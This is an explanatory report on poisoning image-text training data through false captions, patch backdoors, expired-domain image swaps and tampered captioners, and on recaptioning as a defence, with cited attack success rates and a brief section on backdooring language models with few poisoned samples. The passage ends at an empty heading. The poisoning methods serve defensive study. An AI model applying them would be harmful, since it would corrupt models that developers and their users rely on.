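# Recaptioning training images as a defence against poisoned captions

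## How attackers use captions to poison image-text training data

Image-text models are machine-learning systems that connect pictures with language. Some score how well a sentence fits a picture, which makes them useful for search and classification, and others generate pictures from written prompts. They learn from hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs, which developers collect automatically from public web pages. Almost nobody reads the pairs before training starts. Whoever puts a picture on the web can usually also write its caption, so an attacker can publish pairs intended to teach the model a particular mistake. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Recaptioning removes some of the publisher's influence by having a vision-language model look at each picture and write a caption to replace or revise the one from the web. How much influence it removes depends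 on how the attacker used the caption.

### Where the pairs come from

The caption in a scraped pair is usually alt-text, a description that a web page's author attaches to an image in the HTML. Screen readers speak it aloud for visitors who cannot see the image, and search engines use it to index the page. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described how they used alt-text to build what was then the largest public image-text dataset. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text and downloaded them. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then scored how well each remaining image and text matched using CLIP, an OpenAI model, and removed English pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.28. Just under 6 billion of about 50 billion candidate pairs remained.

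LAION published the dataset as a list of web addresses and captions, without the pictures, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images again from wherever they are now hosted. Many people have done so. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists the LAION family as the most common data for open copies of CLIP. The current release, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION issued it after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in the original, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

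Alt-text is poor training material even without an attack. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that a large share of websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for writing it, and the raw scrape is full of boilerplate, spam and text unrelated to the picture. Developers tolerate this because scattered errors do little damage. One wrong caption might link a photo to "invoice" and another might link a different photo to "sunset", but across millions of pairs these errors mostly cancel out. An attacker's wrong captions don't cancel out, because they all push the model in the same direction.

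### Why a false caption teaches a false association

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs from the web. The model has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, of length one. At every training step the model receives a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in the original) and has to work out which of the $N \times N$ possible pairings are the real ones. Write $u_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th image and $v_j$ for the vector of its caption. Training lowers this loss:

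$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_j\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot v_k/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_j\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_k\cdot v_j/\tau)}\right]
$$

The product $u_j\cdot v_j$ measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The left-hand fraction, $p_j$, is the probability that the model assigns to caption $j$, out of all the captions in the batch, given image $j$. The right-hand fraction, $q_j$, is the probability of image $j$ given caption $j$. The loss falls when both go up, so training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch.

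The loss does not depend on whether a caption is true. Its gradient pulls the image and caption of pair $j$ together with a strength proportional to $(1-p_j)+(1-q_j)$, so the pull is strongest for the pairs the model currently scores as least plausible. A half-trained CLIP gives a low score to a photo of a statue captioned "a cat", so training pulls the two together strongly. The loss also pushes the photo away from the accurate captions in the same batch, including any that mention statues.

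The damage shows up when someone uses the model to classify images. CLIP can do this without special training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per candidate label ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), and CLIP picks the label whose text vector is closest to the image vector. If training has moved the statue photo's vector close to those of the cat captions, CLIP labels the photo "cat".

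Text-to-image diffusion models use the same pairs differently. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to estimate that noise using the caption as a hint. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt, as *What the DAAM* (2022) explains for Stable Diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the cross-attention layers that let words influence the denoising. If enough images of statues are captioned "a cat", the network learns to sometimes produce a statue when the prompt says "cat".

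### Two poisons to keep in mind

A poison is a training example that somebody plants to change what a model learns. Two made-up cases illustrate most kinds of poisoning.

In one type of attack, targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses one input and the wrong answer the model should give for it. For example, an attacker might publish a photo of a statue several times, each time with a different caption about cats. The aim is for the trained model to mistake that photo for a cat and behave normally on everything else.

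In the other attack, the attacker collects assorted photos (a beach, a car, a dog), pastes the same small patch onto each, and captions them all "a banana". The photos have nothing in common except the patch, so the model learns to connect the patch with bananas. Afterwards the attacker can put the patch on any photo and the model will label it "banana". A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when a particular signal is present, is called a backdoor, and the signal is called its trigger. A trigger can also be a physical object in the scene or a word in the text.

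Both cases use mismatched-caption poisons, also called dirty-label poisons, in which the attacker pairs an image with a false caption. A clean-label poison has a manipulated image and a caption that correctly describes what a person sees in it. The banana attacker could make clean-label poisons by pasting the patch only onto photos of bananas and leaving the captions unchanged. A human checker would see the patch but find nothing false in the captions. Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result.

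### What the attacker controls

An attack can enter through the text, through the pixels, or through the model that writes the captions.

Text is the easiest part of the data for an attacker to control, since anyone who publishes a web page controls the text that accompanies its images. The statue attack needs only this control, because the photo can stay unaltered. Websites also compress and crop images, which can spoil a trigger in the pixels, but captions usually reach the dataset intact, as Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *ToxicTextCLIP*.

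An attacker who controls the pixels decides what image the developer downloads. The attacker can paste on a patch, swap in a different picture or, more subtly, add an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change to the pixels that makes a model misread the image. Clean-label poisons rely only on control of the pixels, while the banana attack described above also uses control of the text.

An attacker who tampers with the training of the captioner, the vision-language model that writes new captions, can make it write false captions for images the attacker has never seen. This threatens only developers who recaption. Adversarial mislabelling is a different attack, in which the attacker alters an image so that a captioner that has not been tampered with describes it wrongly. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) sorts the published attacks on text-to-image training in a similar way, into dirty-label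 attacks, clean-label attacks and indirect attacks through the captioning model.

### The first attacks on CLIP

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study poisoning in CLIP-like models. They used existing techniques and found that these required little poisoned data. A recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), treats their work as the foundation for later research.

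"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" tested targeted poisoning by picking a random image and a random wrong label from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories of object. The attack took captions containing that label from the training data and attached them to copies of the image. The paper repeated this over 32 CLIP models, each trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed control of about 1% of the data, which would have meant millions of images for the original CLIP.

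An attacker who wants CLIP to classify a photo of a statue as a cat is more likely to succeed by pairing the photo with many different cat captions. If the only caption is "a cat", CLIP can lower the loss by moving the image vector towards the text vector, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving the text vector towards the image vector, in which case it may still not classify the photo as a cat. With many captions, the second option would mean moving every text vector, so it is simpler for the model to move the single image vector.

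Carlini and Terzis used a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch for the backdoor, covering less than 1% of the image's area. Poisoning 300 of the 3 million pairs (0.01%) gave a 50% success rate. The model's vectors for two unrelated photos normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both photos carried the patch, so the patch outweighed most of the rest of the picture. With few poisoned pairs, the attack worked only if the patch was always in the same corner, but beyond about 300, placing it at random made the backdoor much stronger. None of the poisoned models was measurably less accurate on ordinary images, so a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would not have noticed the attack.

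These poisons never had to get past a filter, because Carlini and Terzis inserted them directly into the training set. They argued that routine cleaning would not stop an attacker, since adding a little noise to the image or changing a word in the caption gets a copy past a duplicate detector. That seems right for duplicates, but a CLIP-similarity threshold like LAION's looks harder to get past, because an image of a statue captioned "a cat" should score badly. An attacker who posts images online also has to hope that a crawler will pick them up.

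### Swapping the picture under a fixed caption

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can replace the images in a dataset after it is published. Datasets like LAION's are lists of image addresses and captions. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and serve any images they choose from the old addresses, while the captions in the published index stay the same. The researchers named this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who later downloads it see different images.

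The attacker here has no power over the text at all, and so works backwards. To make a statue photo count as a cat, the attacker searches the index for captions that already mention cats, buys expired domains that host the matching pictures, and serves the statue from every one of those addresses. Each caption was true on the day the curators indexed it and is false on the day somebody downloads the data. The pair is an ordinary mismatched-caption poison, though the attacker has only ever changed pixels. It has also passed the similarity filter already, because the curators scored the original image. (Whether recaptioning catches it is a question for the next section.)

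To measure the effect without harming anyone, Carlini and colleagues made the swaps in their own copy of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million pairs. *LAION-400M* (2021) reports that the dataset excludes pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. Carlini and colleagues chose ten ImageNet labels. For each label, they took 1,000 pairs whose captions contained the word and whose domains were for sale, and replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. The domains for all ten labels together would have cost at most $1,000. They then trained a single CLIP model on the altered dataset. The model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases.

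The 60% figure comes from six pictures out of ten in one trained model, so the uncertainty is large. The 1,000 images used for each target are 0.00025% of the dataset. The same model also trained on ten more sets of 1,000 swapped images, meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe. Nine of those ten sets worked. In total, the model trained on about 20,000 swapped images, or 0.005% of the data.

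At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in any dataset the researchers priced, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. They also bought a few expired domains for each dataset, logged the incoming requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of an earlier attack and found none. The one domain in Conceptual Captions that fitted the pattern of an attack belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

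A direct remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if a single pixel does, and to reject downloads that don't match. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the researchers' recommendation. But websites routinely resize and re-encode images for harmless reasons, so strict checking would cut Conceptual Captions to a third of its size. LAION made its hashes optional, and three large datasets released after the paper had none.

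### How few poisons are enough

Later measurements have mostly confirmed that a small number will do, though the number varies a good deal with the set-up.

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tested an attack on image search in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned a CLIP model, meaning that they trained an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, in which 125 pairs (0.08%) matched texts about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. Afterwards, 93.6% of new sheep queries returned an aeroplane among the top ten results, compared with 20% for randomly chosen queries. The model had not trained on the aeroplane pictures used in the test, so it had learned to link the two categories rather than just memorising pairs.

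Some captions that contain the target word work poorly as poison. Carlini and Terzis gave the example of a caption about a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home, which has little to do with basketball. Yao and colleagues selected captions whose background details suited the target label and had a model write more like them. They attacked 24 pictures in a training set of 1 million pairs, with 35 false captions for each picture. Their captions succeeded for 23 of the 24 pictures, compared with 15 for an earlier method of writing captions. Using more than 35 captions per picture did not help further. They also built a backdoor triggered by text. After training on 100 poisoned pairs, adding the nonsense word "zx" to the end of a search query made a picture of a boat the top result 92.7% of the time.

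Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested the patch attack with "banana" as the target. Poisoning 0.01% of the data gave them a 100% success rate, compared with 50% for Carlini and Terzis at the same share. Different captions may explain part of the gap, since Huang and colleagues used template sentences that name the target outright. The type of image encoder also matters. The 100% was for ResNet-50, an older design, while for a vision transformer, the more modern kind, they report 99.8% with ten times as much poison. The difference was larger for clean-label poisons, which put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas. At 0.07% of the data, these succeeded 95% of the time against ResNet-50 and 19% against the transformer.

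A larger dataset protects the developer if an attack's success depends on the poisons' share of the data, but not if it depends on their absolute number. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 patched images worked about equally well whether the training set held 50,000 pairs or 3 million, while 75 worked until the set reached about a million pairs and then began to fail. This suggests that an attack needs a minimum number of poisons, which rises slowly, if at all, as the dataset grows. Work on language models has produced similar results. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo during fine-tuning, alongside anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a similar result for 250 documents and models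 of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and concludes that the absolute number is what matters.

The case is weaker for image-text models at full scale. The only result here from hundreds of millions of pairs is from the expired-domain experiment, which has results for only one dose, 1,000 images per target, so it's unclear whether 100 would have been enough. As a share of the data, 1,000 in 400 million equals 7.5 in 3 million, which is two and a half times the share with which Carlini and Terzis got 40%. The rise to 60% could therefore come from the larger share as easily as from the larger number. The practical conclusion still holds, because one person with a modest budget could poison even the larger numbers of images.

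Text-to-image models seem no safer, because although they train on billions of images, any one concept typically appears in only thousands, and the attacker's images compete only with those. *Nightshade* (2023) describes an attack that controlled what SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, generated for a single prompt, using fewer than 100 specially optimised images.

Backdoors can arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the dataset. A trigger pattern recovered from their own CLIP model caused the model to misidentify 92% of unrelated test photos as the cake. The same procedure had a 99% success rate on a publicly released model.

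These attacks set a high bar for any defence that works on the training data. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found in *Better Safe than Sorry* that when 0.01% of the data was poisoned, CLIP learned the false pairs so well in one pass that their similarity scores no longer distinguished them from clean ones. They concluded that a developer has to keep most of the poison out before training begins and throughout training. A method that catches 90% of the poison would still leave 100 of the 1,000 swapped images in place, which is enough for some of the attacks above to succeed.

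## How recaptioning works and how much original text it keeps

Unlike a filter, recaptioning can remove a false caption that nobody has noticed, and it keeps the picture. Developers adopted it to improve their training data, and any security benefit was a side effect. To improve quality, many also keep some of the original alt-text or show it to the captioner, and both practices can still let an attacker's captions affect training.

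### From web page to training pair

*What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Recap-DataComp-1B, an open dataset of about 1.3 billion recaptioned web images. It is a good worked example because its method is public. Most other pipelines have the same steps.

1. **Download.** The developer fetches each picture from its web address, along with the alt-text.
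2. **Resize.** The developer shrinks or crops the picture to the size that the image encoder accepts.
3. **Encode.** The image encoder, in this case one taken from CLIP, turns the picture into vectors. A small two-layer network then converts these into the kind of vectors that a language model uses for words.
4. **Prompt.** The language model, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, receives the converted vectors and an instruction: "Please generate a detailed caption of this image. Please be as descriptive as possible."
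5. **Generate.** The language model writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, up to 128 tokens. It always takes the most probable next token, so the same picture gives the same caption every time.
6. **Filter.** Some developers score the new pairs with CLIP and drop poor matches. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, found that this still helped, even though generated captions fit their images better than alt-text does.
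7. **Train.** The downstream model learns from the new pairs, sometimes with the old ones mixed in.

The captioner assigns a probability to every possible caption. If $i$ is the image, $F(i)$ the encoder's output and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ the tokens of the caption, then

$$
P(t \mid i) = \prod_{j} P\big(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},\,F(i)\big)
$$

The alt-text doesn't appear in this expression, but it affected which images were available to recaption. DataComp-1B contains 1.3 billion pairs selected from 12.8 billion, partly by CLIP similarity between each image and its alt-text.

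One picture in the dataset had the alt-text "Western Kingbird". The captioner wrote a much fuller description, "A small, gray and yellow bird with a black beak and black eyes", followed by details of the branch and the plumage, but it left out the species. Other alt-text contains no useful description to lose. In an example from OpenAI's researchers, the alt-text for a picture of a bathtub was an advertisement, "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", and their captioner described a white modern bathtub on a wooden floor.

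### Why developers started recaptioning

The bathtub example comes from *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, in which Betker, Goh and colleagues describe how OpenAI captioned the training data for its image generator DALL-E 3. Text-to-image models were ignoring parts of the prompt, and the researchers blamed the training captions, which tend to leave out background objects, positions, numbers, colours and any text visible in the picture. They trained otherwise identical models on different captions and generated 50,000 images with each. Images from the models trained on 95% generated captions matched short human captions slightly better than images from a model trained only on the original text, and matched detailed descriptions much better.

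Recaptioning can also have a large effect on image search. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), Stone, Soltau and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained CLIP-style models on the same 100 million images with different text. Given a detailed description, the model trained on alt-text ranked the right image first 53.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the model trained on generated captions. Better text can also make up for having fewer images. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports slightly better image search from training on 150 million image-text pairs, with the text enriched by a model, than on a well-known filtered set of 2 billion pairs.

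The improvement in the captions themselves is harder to judge. Li and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rate 10,000 captions from 1 to 5 for fluency and fit, and the average rose from 3.71 to 4.14. They also report that a version of CLIP adapted to long text scored the new captions at 89.91 and the old ones at 10.09, which they describe as nearly nine times higher. With ordinary CLIP the figures were 49.57 and 50.43. Each pair adds up to 100, so the figures look like shares split between two competing captions rather than separate similarity scores. If so, ordinary CLIP scored the two about equally.

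### Three ways to use the new captions

With full replacement, the developer discards the alt-text and trains only on generated captions. A statue photo that an attacker captioned "a cat" gets a caption about a statue. This also works when an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces a cat photo with a statue, as long as the developer captions the same copy of the image that it trains on. Someone who downloads a ready-made list of image addresses and generated captions is still exposed, because an attacker can swap an image after it was captioned.

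With random mixing, the developer keeps both texts and chooses between them whenever the image comes up in training. Li and colleagues write the rule as

$$
\text{caption} =
\begin{cases}
\text{original alt-text} & \text{with probability } p\\
\text{generated caption} & \text{with probability } 1-p
\end{cases}
$$

The mixing ratio $p$ is the probability of using an image's original caption, so $p=0$ means full replacement and $p=1$ means no recaptioning. The caption is chosen again each time the image is used, so a model trained for several passes over the data will usually be trained on both captions. Li and colleagues chose $p=0.8$ for their CLIP models, which means that training still uses an attacker's caption four times out of five.

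Instead of mixing at random, Nguyen and colleagues kept the alt-text for the 30% of images where it had the highest CLIP similarity and used generated captions for the rest, so a false caption stays only if it scores well. *CLIPS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained on both texts at once, pairing every image with its alt-text and with one random sentence from the generated caption, so the original text is always present.

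In alt-text-conditioned recaptioning, the captioner sees the alt-text as well as the image and writes a caption that draws on both. If $a$ is the alt-text, the probability of each token becomes

$$
P\big(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},\,a,\,F(i)\big)
$$

When the captioner receives the publisher's alt-text as input, a false claim in that text can reappear in the new caption. This can happen even if the developer then discards the alt-text and trains only on the new captions, which looks like full replacement from the outside.

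### Why CLIP models do badly without alt-text

Keeping some of the original text helps CLIP, even if generated captions describe pictures better, because models trained on generated captions alone are much worse at classification. Li and colleagues trained the same mid-sized CLIP model at eleven mixing ratios. The table shows six of them, with accuracy on ImageNet and the average of four scores for matching images to captions.

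| Mixing ratio $p$ | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average retrieval score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (generated captions only) | 36.0 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| 0.2 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| 0.4 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| 0.8 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| 1 (alt-text only) | 69.7 | 60.6 |

Using the original alt-text 10% of the time recovers about two thirds of the ImageNet accuracy lost by dropping it entirely. Li and colleagues chose 80% because it gave most of the retrieval benefit while lowering ImageNet accuracy by half a point. A developer worried about captions written by attackers could reasonably choose 40%, which has the best average retrieval score of the eleven settings but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 3 points. The best share also depends on the model, since Li and colleagues found that 60% worked better than 80% for retrieval with a larger text encoder.

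Alt-text makes a dataset more varied. Nguyen and colleagues found that individual generated captions fit their images better than alt-text did, but that the captions as a whole contained fewer distinct three-word sequences. This lack of variety mattered more as the dataset grew. With 128 million candidate pairs, unfiltered generated captions gave 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet, against 17.6% for unfiltered alt-text. With 1.28 billion, the best filtered alt-text gave 63.1%, and generated captions gave at most 53.3%. Combining the two gave the best results at both sizes, 31.7% and 64.3%.

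Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested whether generated captions could replace alt-text. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, they trained CLIP on 300 million web images with several kinds of caption. Alt-text alone gave 65.7% on ImageNet, short generated captions of 10 to 15 tokens gave 49.1%, and longer ones of 40 to 60 tokens gave 27.3%. Mixing short captions with alt-text gave 66.6% and raised the share of images matched to the right caption on COCO, a standard set of captioned photos, from 54.2% to 66.7%. The best mixture had about 40–50% alt-text, well below the 80% Li and colleagues chose, perhaps because the Apple captions were shorter and closer to the text in the tests.

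Lai and colleagues also counted the distinct named things in each kind of caption and found more in the alt-text. As in the kingbird example, a captioner may replace a species name with a general phrase such as "a small bird". If it does this for hundreds of species, CLIP can't learn their names from those captions.

However, missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. Lai and colleagues used labelled examples to fit a simple classifier on top of their trained image encoders, so that the text encoder no longer mattered. The model trained on longer generated captions rose from 27.3% to 75.7%, against 78.3% for the alt-text model, which cut the gap between them from 38 points to less than 3. The image encoder had therefore learned nearly as much from generated captions, and most of the shortfall was in connecting pictures with short label texts such as "a photo of a cat". Consistent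 with this, Liu and colleagues found that CLIP learned better from one sentence of a generated caption than from the whole caption. This suggests that shorter, more varied captions could reduce the need for alt-text, although even Apple's short captions fell 17 points behind when used alone.

### Text-to-image models need less of it

Text-to-image models can be trained on far less original text. Betker and colleagues compared blends with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% generated captions. The 65% blend performed so much worse than the others that they dropped it halfway through. The more generated text they used, the better the images matched their captions. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% generated captions and 5% original text.

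They kept the 5% of human-written text to make the model less likely to depend on quirks of the captioner. A captioner might start every caption with "a", or end every one with a full stop, and a model trained only on such captions may do badly when a user's prompt looks different. They also used GPT-4, a language model, to expand short prompts into long descriptions like those the image model was trained on.

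Stability AI kept much more of the original text when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the company used 50% original and 50% generated captions because it was concerned the model would otherwise forget concepts the captioner didn't know. So two well-known image generators from about the same period differ tenfold in how often they were trained on a publisher's caption.

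Other experiments don't settle who was right, because the answer depends on the test prompts. Li and colleagues trained text-to-image models at eight mixing ratios and measured image quality by FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones (lower is better). With detailed prompts, generated captions alone scored 27.8 and alt-text alone 36.2. With short prompts written by people, generated captions alone scored 37.6 and alt-text alone 32.5, while the best result was 31.3 at $p=0.75$. They used no alt-text for their largest model.

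In the Apple experiments, which scored models on whether they drew the requested objects, colours and positions, longer generated captions mixed with alt-text came top with 67.4%. Short generated captions alone were close behind at 66.1%, and alt-text alone scored 62.3%. A developer who wanted to drop the original text entirely would have given up little, provided the captions were short. (Longer generated captions on their own scored only 59.1%.)

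### Captioners that also see the alt-text

Mixing keeps names like "Western Kingbird" because it keeps the whole alt-text, including any spam or falsehoods. Giving the alt-text to the captioner instead is meant to keep the names and discard the rest.

The most thoroughly documented version is Meta's *Altogether* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the idea that whoever posted a picture probably knows best what it shows. In its example, a hired annotator might write "lizard" for a photo that the person who posted it had labelled "common iguana, 06/01/2004". The researchers therefore asked annotators to edit the alt-text of about 23,000 images, deleting what wasn't in the picture and adding what was missing, and then had the results edited again. They trained a small captioner to do the same, using the image and up to 128 tokens of alt-text. During training they sometimes left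 the alt-text blank so that the captioner could also work without it.

Xu and colleagues tested the captioner on 500 Wikipedia images. The original alt-text had an average CLIP score of 29.3, where a higher score means a closer match to the picture. The captioner's text scored 33.3 with the right alt-text as input and 32.4 with none. The score fell to 29.4 when they gave the captioner alt-text from a randomly chosen image.

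The last number matters most for poisoning. The captioner did clearly worse with the wrong alt-text than with none, whereas an image-only captioner would have scored the same with any alt-text. By another measure the harm was slight. The overlap between noun phrases in the captioner's text and in captions written by people was 19.2 with no alt-text, 18.7 with random alt-text and 25.2 with the right alt-text. So the captioner was misled to some extent but still described much of the picture. Random alt-text is also a mild test, because most of it will be obviously irrelevant, whereas an attacker can choose a false caption that suits the image.

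Xu and colleagues found that text-to-image models did best when trained on 100% generated captions, while CLIP did best with only 15%. The publisher's words can still reach CLIP directly, because it trains on the original alt-text 85% of the time, and indirectly, because the captioner that generates the remaining captions takes the alt-text as input.

On a larger scale, Stone and colleagues similarly recaptioned 1 billion images with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which received each picture, its alt-text and the title of its web page. The new captions name places that would be hard to recognise from the pixels, such as a particular cricket stadium in Nagpur. The captioner also transcribes writing in the picture, such as the trail number and directions on a wooden signpost. A publisher could therefore get words into a new caption through the alt-text, the page title or the image itself.

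They also tested leaving out the alt-text. The share of correct first results fell from 90.3% to 89.3% for detailed descriptions, and from 39.2% to 31.5% for the short captions in COCO. They call both drops slight, which seems fair only for the first.

*RICO* (2025) describes two methods, VeCLIP and CapsFusion, in which one model captions the image and a separate language model then merges that caption with the alt-text. Xu and colleagues point out that the language model has no access to the image, so it can't check whether the alt-text is true. Merged captions also seem to train CLIP poorly. Lai and colleagues got 39.0% on ImageNet with captions that blended in the alt-text, far below the 66.2% they got by alternating between alt-text and generated captions of similar length.

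### What developers use now

Recaptioning has become normal for text-to-image models. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of 13 popular models released between 2022 and October 2024. They found no concrete information on the training data or captions for three of them (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX). Nine of the other ten used images from the internet, according to their documentation. All eight documented models from DALL-E 3 onwards used generated captions. OpenAI and Google built their own captioners for two of these models, and the other six used publicly available ones, which an attacker can download and study.

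"Uses generated captions" covers a wide range of practice, as the choices described above show:

| Downstream model | What the captioner receives | Original alt-text in training |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Image | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Image | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, largest text-to-image model | Image | None |
| Li and colleagues, CLIP | Image | 80% |
| Lai and colleagues, best CLIP mixture | Image | About 40–50% |
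| Xu and colleagues, text-to-image | Image and alt-text | None directly |
| Xu and colleagues, CLIP | Image and alt-text | 85% |
| Stone and colleagues, CLIP | Image, alt-text and page title | None directly |

More recent datasets go beyond pairing each image with a single alt-text. *RealSyn* (2025) takes images from web documents, searches for several existing texts that seem relevant to each, and adds generated text. An image can therefore be paired with text written by someone other than its publisher. *S1-MMAlign* (2026) recaptions figures from scientific papers and gives the captioner context as well as the figure, which raised the average CLIP score by 18%. The developer then also has to trust whoever wrote that context.

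By contrast, *LAION-BVD* (2026), a very large open video dataset, includes generated captions for 300 million video frames. A frame cut from a video has no alt-text, so such data may have no human-written captions to fall back on or compare with.

### What it costs

Captioning a million images takes little computing time by the standards of AI training, but captioning a billion takes a lot. Nguyen and colleagues ran BLIP2, a fairly small captioner, at 75 images per second on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. That comes to about 3.7 chip-hours per million images, or 4,740 for their full set of 1.28 billion. Scoring the images with CLIP took another 725. The total was nearly six times the 960 chip-hours needed to train one of their CLIP models on the same data. However, the captions can be reused, and captioning adds proportionally less computing time when the model being trained is bigger.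 By Nguyen and colleagues' figures, training OpenAI's best original CLIP took about 86,000 chip-hours.

Newer pipelines use more compute per image. *LAION-BVD* used 256 A100s and reports a speed of 8.3 images per second. This must be the speed of one chip, since 300 million frames would otherwise have taken more than a year. It isn't clear whether the figure is for the large video frames or for smaller web images, which are faster to process. Either way, a million frames would take at least 33 chip-hours, about nine times as many as with BLIP2.

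Costs like these push developers towards small captioners that they can run themselves. Li and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4V for billions of images would have cost more than 10,000 times as much as their own approach. Xu and colleagues chose a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, partly because it ran 13 times faster than one with 13 billion. The loss in quality can be small. When Stone and colleagues replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with a smaller version, the rate of correct first results for detailed descriptions fell only from 90.3% to 88.4%.

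Cost also limits how many captions a developer generates for each image and how many captioners it uses. Apple's MobileCLIP project generated five captions each for billions of images, all with a single captioner, and *MobileCLIP2* (2025) reports that most of the benefit came from the first one or two. A developer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to pay for more captions, or for a second captioner that could catch the first one's mistakes.

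## What recaptioning does to false captions and caption triggers

An attacker who controls only the alt-text can't influence a caption that a model generates from the picture alone. Replacing all the alt-text with such captions should therefore stop any attack that depends on a false caption, though the experimental support for this is mostly indirect. The protection is weaker if the developer keeps some of the alt-text, includes it in the captioning model's input, or downloads the pictures after someone else has captioned them.

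### The statue and the banana under full replacement

Suppose an attacker posts the statue photo 1,000 times, with a different cat caption each time. The captioner receives each copy with an instruction to describe it and writes something like "a bronze statue of a man on a horse", so the attacker's copies become correctly labelled training examples. Training then pulls the photo towards captions about statues and pushes it away from any cat captions in the same batch, because those belong to other pictures.

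The banana attack also fails, even though the patch is still in the pictures. For each image $j$ in a batch, the image-to-text half of the CLIP loss moves the image vector in the direction

$$
v_j-\sum_{k}p_{jk}\,v_k
$$

where $v_j$ is the vector of the image's own caption and $p_{jk}$ is the probability that the model gives to caption $k$ for that image. The patch is the only thing the attacker's photos have in common, so what the model learns about it depends on the sum of these terms over all the photos. If every caption says "banana", the terms all point towards bananas and add up. If the captions describe a beach, a car and a dog, the terms point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. The captioner might mention the patch ("with a small checkerboard in the corner"), but that would teach the model something true.

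Repeated photos could still create a backdoor after recaptioning, because identical photos can get identical captions. Huang and colleagues found that repeated birthday-cake pictures with identical captions had created one by accident. A thousand copies of the statue photo might have a similar effect if the developer doesn't remove duplicates, but the attacker could no longer make the model associate the photo with "cat".

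### What the experiments measured

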